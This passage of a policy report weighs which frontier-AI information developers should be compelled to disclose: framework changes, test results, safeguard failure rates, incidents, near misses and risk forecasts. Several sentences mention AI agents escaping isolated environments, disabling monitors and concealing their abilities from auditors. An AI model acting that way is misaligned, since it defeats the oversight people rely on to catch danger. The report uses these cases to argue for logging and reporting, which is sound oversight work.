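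| Information | Changes a decision? | Checkable by others? | Hidden when bad? | Would a duty stop it being produced? | Harm from publishing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework and its changes | Yes | Yes, by comparing versions | Often | No, but promises may get vaguer | Low | Compelled publication |
| Training compute | Somewhat; it decides which laws apply | Yes, from hardware records | Near a legal threshold | No | Helps rivals | Compelled confidential filing |
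| Whether the developer ran specified tests | Yes | Yes, from logs | Yes | No, if the law requires the tests | Very low | Compelled publication |
| Test methods | Yes | Yes, with access to the model | If they are weak | Rarely | Low, apart from the test questions | Compelled publication, without the questions |
| Dangerous-capability results | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes, unless the law requires testing | Moderate to high | Compelled confidential filing; the public learns the danger level |
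| Safeguard performance | Yes | Partly, by attacking the public product | Yes | Yes, unless the law requires testing | Low for failure rates, high for the attacks | Compelled publication of failure rates |
| Internal deployment | Yes | Only with access | Yes | Yes for risk assessments, less for usage figures | Moderate | Compelled confidential filing |
| Incidents on a statutory list | Yes | Often, from victims and logs | Yes | Yes, if poor monitoring goes unpunished | High until the developer fixes the fault | Compelled confidential filing, then publication |
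| Near misses | Yes, in large numbers | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Moderate | Voluntary, with protection |
| Forecasts of catastrophic risk | Yes | Not for years, if ever | It depends on the audience | Yes | Low | Duty to state the method |

Nine of the ten items in the table fall under some kind of duty, partly because legislators and researchers had already identified them as important. Most of what a developer knows isn't in the table and should stay voluntary, including findings nobody has thought to ask for.

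### Items with a fairly clear answer

The easiest item to compel is whether a developer ran a specified test, because an auditor can check the logs and an attacker learns almost nothing from the answer. But SB 53 doesn't specify any tests, so a developer can choose easy ones and truthfully report that it ran them all. California's November recommendations would have the state set baseline standards and would require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

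The case for mandatory disclosure is almost as clear for the safety framework. Zhu's count of unannounced changes is reason enough to require developers to publish a redline and a short list of what became weaker. Attackers gain nothing from comparing the two versions.

Training compute is easy to verify but a poor guide to danger, since more efficient training lets developers build equally capable models with less compute. A regulator still needs the figure to know which developers the law covers. Only a handful of models exceed the threshold of 10^26 operations today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. A confidential filing is enough, because publishing the exact number would do little for the public and might help rivals a good deal.

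Developers should publish a safeguard's failure rate because outsiders can detect a false figure. Suppose a developer reports that testers got past a filter in 2% of attempts, and an outside group then succeeds in 30 of 200. At a true rate of 2%, the group would expect about four successes, so luck can't explain the gap. The outside group may have attacked more skilfully, so the developer should also publish how long its testers worked and what help they had.

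For internal deployment, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that developers disclose how far AI has automated their research, every quarter and after any material change. The government would keep these filings confidential and publish an aggregate report once a year. But an aggregate can hide the company of greatest concern. If five developers have experts review 90% of changes to their training pipelines and a sixth has them review 10%, the average is about 77%, which seems tolerable. The published report should therefore give the lowest figure as well as the average, even if it doesn't name the company.

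A statute should list the observable events that count as incidents. It should require developers to report each incident to an authority at once and to the public after they have repaired the fault.

### Should dangerous-capability results be public?

Publishing these results in full would let researchers, customers and journalists compare developers without relying on an office that may never read the filings it receives. Voluntary publication has been patchy. A test score is a fact about the company's own product, so a duty to publish it is easier to defend in court than most disclosure duties.

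A drawback of publishing precise scores from tests run before safeguards are added is that they show thieves which model weights are worth stealing. Developers may also test less rigorously if they fear bad headlines. Kolt and colleagues would share evaluation results with governments, independent experts and other developers that contribute information. This keeps the results from the general public without relying on a single recipient.

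Invented numbers help to locate the disagreement. Say a thorough test finds 80% of dangers and a superficial one finds 20%. If the law makes results public, 40% of developers test thoroughly, and if it keeps them confidential, 70% do. Testing then finds

0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 20% = 44% of dangers with publication, and

0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62% with confidentiality.

If public pressure made developers deal with every danger they found, a regulator would have to deal with at least 71% (44/62) of the dangers in its confidential filings to do as well. An office with one expert and no power to stop a release probably wouldn't manage that.

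Confidential filing is still the better starting point, because a legislature can publish the results later if the office proves useless. But the public should learn which danger level a model reached and when the developer tested it. To guard against neglect, the law could also require the developer to publish the results, without the details that help attackers, if the office hasn't recorded a review within, say, 90 days.

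### Should developers have to report near misses?

Kolt and colleagues propose that developers report near misses as well as concrete harms, and that this information be shared with other contributing developers as well as governments. Sharing it with developers makes sense because a rival's system may have the same fault, and its engineers can look for it the same day. A voluntary scheme would leave out any company that chose not to join, and the railways' experience suggests that most companies could make that choice.

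The usual objection to a reporting duty is that engineers could record fewer near misses, but the drop would have to be severe before the authority lost information. Suppose that engineers at one company record 300 near misses a year, and the company voluntarily shares 20% of them, or 60. If a mandate raised that share to 90%, the authority would receive fewer reports only if the engineers recorded fewer than 67, a fall of 78%.

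The company could lose much more than the state. If the engineers recorded 100 near misses under the mandate, the authority would receive 90, which is 50% more than before, but the engineers, who are best placed to fix the system, would have 200 fewer records to help them find faults. The strongest argument for leaving near-miss reporting voluntary is therefore that a mandate could weaken safety work inside the company. This argument holds only if people can choose whether to record a near miss.

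That argument is much weaker where software keeps the record. Logs can show that an agent left its isolated environment or switched off a monitor, even if no engineer reports it. If the law also requires adequate logs, it can require developers to report those events even when they did no harm, and leave only the rest to a protected voluntary channel.

### Should developers have to forecast catastrophe?

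A legislature needs warning well before a danger arrives, and developers see the relevant trends first. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin cites evidence that full recursive self-improvement might become possible as soon as the summer of 2027, and argues that measures to slow it have to be in place within nine months at most. If he is right, officials don't have time to infer the trend from published models.

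Some executives already offer forecasts. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* notes that Dario Amodei has put the chance that "things go really, really badly" at 25%. The figure is hard to use on its own because it comes without a definition of "badly", a time frame, or an explanation of how he arrived at it. Another executive could give the same 25% and mean a severe economic shock within 50 years.

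The case against compelling developers to estimate the probability of catastrophe is that nobody knows how to produce a meaningful number. The American Enterprise Institute's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* draws on work by the institute's Bronwyn Howell, who separates risk, where people can estimate the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they can't. A drug has fixed chemical properties, but a language model's behaviour depends on an almost unlimited range of inputs and uses. On this view, a mandatory estimate would make a guess look like a measurement. Requiring developers to give an opinion on a contested subject would also invite a First Amendment challenge like the one that stopped California's climate-risk reports.

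Howell's distinction is a good objection to requiring developers to disclose a probability of catastrophe. It is a weaker objection to requiring forecasts of nearer events that later tests can check, but those forecasts should stay voluntary until outsiders run the tests.

Requiring developers to state their method avoids most of these problems. Anthropic wouldn't have to estimate the probability of catastrophe, but it would have to explain how it assesses the danger, over what period, and which observations would lead it to stop a project. A developer might answer only that its leaders use their judgement. That answer would still be useful, because it would tell readers that a company spending billions on the technology has no better method.

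Officials can also make their own forecasts if the law requires developers to report the right facts. Suppose a developer's filings show that AI agents completed 10% of its research tasks without human help in one quarter, 20% in the next and 40% in the third. An official can extrapolate to 80% in the fourth without asking for the company's opinion. The trend may not continue, but the official judging whether it will has less at stake than the developer.

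### What rival proposals assume

Carnegie's report on implementing SB 53, by Ziosi and her co-authors, defends the law's evidence-first approach, which assumes that public bodies can verify what developers tell them and that the evidence will arrive before the important decisions. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) questions the first assumption, saying that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It quotes Newsom's verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough". Wiblin's timetable challenges the second assumption, since a law that spends two years collecting evidence would not help against a danger expected in one year. The Carnegie report itself calls for a response to recursive self-improvement, so the disagreement is mostly about how much time remains.

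The proposal by Kolt and colleagues depends on who receives the information. They want government recipients to have secure systems, technical competence, independence, and the authority and resources to act, a combination they call a new "muscle" that governments will need to grow. They also suggest sending cyber findings to cybersecurity agencies and biological findings to biosecurity agencies. This would bring more expertise to each report, but an agency that saw only its own share might not notice that a company was weak in every area. Their rule that keeps commercially sensitive details from rivals is sensible, though it also protects an interest of their own, since Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind and two co-authors were employed there.

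Another approach would extend the disclosure duties in securities law to more AI companies. Tech Policy Press' *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* criticizes the JOBS Act, a 2012 statute, for letting AI companies raise vast sums without public filings. Its remedies include counting the investors behind pooled investment vehicles, narrowing the exemption for employee shareholders and capping how much a company can raise privately before it must report. The proposal assumes that information important to investors is also what the public needs. That is a fair assumption about a lawsuit or a stolen model, but it fails when the harm falls on people with no stake in the company and leaves its profits intact. Existing filings rarely mention such harm. Anthropic's listing has also made the JOBS Act loophole less important, at least for the largest developers.

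John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. This is a strong argument against writing a particular biological test into a statute, but a much weaker one against requiring developers to list every change to their frameworks, since that rule would make as much sense in ten years as it does now.

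### Offering developers a menu

Like the disclosure laws, *The Economics of Regulating AI* by the Harvard economist Roland Fryer starts from the problem that a regulator can't observe a developer's true costs and daily conduct, and that the developer takes advantage of this. But Fryer distrusts uniform duties. He says companies he works with have abandoned hiring algorithms that chose better than people did, because they feared liability under Illinois's rules on AI in employment. Those rules have little in common with a duty to report an escaped agent, so the example doesn't show that frontier disclosure laws do harm.

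A blog summary of the article, *WSJ Opinion*, describes his alternative. A developer could give a certified auditor full access in return for lighter compliance requirements, or keep its secrets and accept strict liability for the harm it causes. A safe company would choose the auditor and a risky one would choose liability, so the choice would reveal which kind of company it is.

Suppose a safe developer causes $10 million of expected harm a year and a risky one causes $60 million. The audit track costs $4 million, plus a $100 million penalty if the auditor finds a hidden danger. The auditor finds one 80% of the time at the risky developer and never at the safe one. The table gives each developer's expected cost in millions of dollars.

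| Situation | Safe, audit | Safe, liability | Risky, audit | Risky, liability | What they choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 4 | 10 | 84 | 60 | The safe one takes the audit, the risky one liability |
| Auditor finds only 30% of hidden dangers | 4 | 10 | 34 | 60 | Both take the audit |
| Developers can pay only a quarter of the harm | 4 | 2.5 | 84 | 15 | Both take liability |

The menu reveals which developers are risky only in the first of the three cases. Frontier AI probably combines the failures in the other two, since current audits miss a good deal and the damages from a catastrophe could exceed any developer's assets. The summary adds that companies sometimes don't know whether they are risky. A developer whose model conceals its abilities might choose the audit in good faith.

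Uniform disclosure can yield information, contrary to the blog's claim. Two developers under the same duty to publish a failure rate will publish different rates, and outsiders can learn from the difference if somebody checks the rates. A menu might still work for ordinary harms that a company can afford to pay for.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a menu with a different reward, much like the 2025 version of SB 813. Developers that opt into private certification would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. This protection would attract every developer, including risky ones, so the proposal relies even more heavily on strict certifiers.

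### Disclosure without the power to stop a release

Some critics think the argument about disclosure misses the point. The Common Dreams essay argues that liability and insurance assume somebody can pay for the damage afterwards, and nobody can pay for existential damage. It calls for licensing, independent testing before deployment and legal authority to halt dangerous work. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, also calls for mandatory vetting to determine whether a frontier model is safe enough to release. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* would eventually let approved private assurers take over much of the checking, but would keep the government's authority to act when they fail.

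These proposals assume that officials can tell dangerous models from safe ones well enough to justify the resulting delays. Their judgement may not need to be very accurate. Suppose that 5 of 100 models are dangerous, and that a test catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. Officials would block four dangerous models and nine or ten safe ones. Using the test is worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as delaying a safe one, and a catastrophe would do far more.

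A more serious worry is that the government could abuse its power to compel disclosure. Ball's *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* argues that a licensing body would face political pressure from the industry and its opponents, and that no single body could cover such a wide range of risks. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* says that no clear thresholds determine when a company has broken its commitments, and that an administration could use its powers against a model it considered "too woke".

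The American government has already restricted models without any such statute. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). The White House reportedly also pressed OpenAI to limit a release, and officials lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations. A statute could narrow this power. The Center for American Progress wants any attempt to restrict a model to come with mandatory disclosures, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict development that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

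A power to block releases would change several answers in the table. SB 53's transparency report arrives on the day of release, when officials have no time to object. If California gains the shutdown power its November recommendations describe, capability results should reach the state some weeks before release. The power would also give developers a stronger reason not to look for bad results, since they would have more to lose from finding them. Disclosure can't replace the power to act, but unless developers also have a duty to test, officials with that power might receive only reassuring results.

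### What compliance costs, and who can afford it

There are few public figures for the cost of these laws, and the cost varies greatly between items. A redline takes almost no work, and a list of completed tests can be taken straight from the logs, but a quarterly analysis of internal deployment may take several experts weeks.

Much of the cost doesn't depend on a company's size. Suppose the duties in the table take eight full-time staff at $400,000 each, and the developer also buys a limited audit for $600,000, the top of Brundage and colleagues' range. The total is $3.8 million a year. That is 19% of revenue for a company with $20 million and 0.8% for one with $500 million, the point at which the state laws' heavier duties begin. The total is also nearly four times California's maximum fine for a single violation, so a company that cared only about money might prefer to risk the fine.

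Deeper scrutiny costs more. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, according to *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion article in The American Conservative that accuses Anthropic of seeking rules its smaller rivals can't afford. At $200 million a year, the same contract would take 40% of the revenue of a company at the $500 million threshold. That cost supports the article's complaint if a law requires all developers to have embedded evaluators, but it has little bearing on a duty to publish a list of changes.

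The state laws address the complaint mainly by exempting companies below the revenue threshold from most duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, likewise argue that statutes should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. But an attacker could also use a dangerous model from a developer below the threshold. Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) describes the general problem that a broad definition burdens harmless models and a narrow one misses dangerous ones.

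Legislators could set different duties for developers of different sizes. They could require every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to publish changes to its framework, say which specified tests it ran and report listed incidents, because these duties cost little. Only large developers would have to hire auditors and file quarterly analyses of internal use. If a small developer's first results looked worrying, a public body could test the model itself, at some cost to the state but without bankrupting the company.

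Common formats would reduce compliance work for everyone. Mondaq reports that OpenAI designed its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the requirements of California, New York and Illinois together, so a third state law adds much less work than the first did. That saving disappears if the laws' definitions diverge, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that states and countries still disagree on scope and key definitions. Some of the work also falls on other businesses. Tam's *United States*, a law firm's overview, advises companies that use frontier models to review their contracts for new safety and reporting obligations.

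### Moving an item from voluntary to mandatory

Any fixed list of duties will become outdated, because some things that nobody can measure in 2026 will become routine to measure. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that regulators begin mostly with broad principles, closely supervise how developers apply them, and write more specific rules over time. This advice depends on stated assumptions, including that safety practices are still young and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at setting detailed rules. Those assumptions can stop holding at different times for different items, so regulators can require a standard count of disabled monitors before there is a science of catastrophe forecasting.

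A regulator could phase in disclosure of an item. While measurement is poor, developers would only have to state their method. Once independent teams could measure the same thing and get similar results, developers would file their results in confidence. After about a year of filings, the results would be published unless the developer or the regulator could show what harm publication would do.

Two teams can pass the test of agreement without measuring anything. Suppose each team judges whether ten models have a dangerous capability, and the rule requires them to agree on at least nine. Teams that guessed by coin flip would pass only about 1% of the time. But if the capability is rare and each team independently calls 90% of models safe whatever the evidence, they will agree on any one model 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) and pass the test about 44% of the time. The ten models should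 therefore include several known to have the capability. Even then, two teams that use the same flawed method can agree and both be wrong, so they should use different methods.

Regulators should also be able to remove items from the list. If every new model passes a safety test, or every one fails it, the result no longer helps anyone choose between them, and a regulator could replace the test with one that does. Automatic expiry dates would remove outdated duties, but they would also let a company end a useful one by lobbying to delay its renewal. It is safer to keep a duty in force until the regulator has approved a replacement.

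Someone also needs legal authority to make these changes. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that an earlier version of the bill let the attorney general make rules, but the final law instead has the state's Department of Technology send recommendations to the legislature. This keeps elected legislators in control of who must disclose what, which matters when a duty affects free speech and trade secrets. But legislatures are slow, and an item might wait a year or more after the measurement was ready. A workable compromise would let an agency add factual items that meet the agreement test, with public notice and a right of appeal, while the legislature kept any decision to compel a forecast or an opinion.

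Safeguard failure rates and the share of training changes that experts review are good candidates for the first additions to mandatory disclosure. Developers already have the records needed to calculate both, and an auditor could check the figures by recounting a sample.
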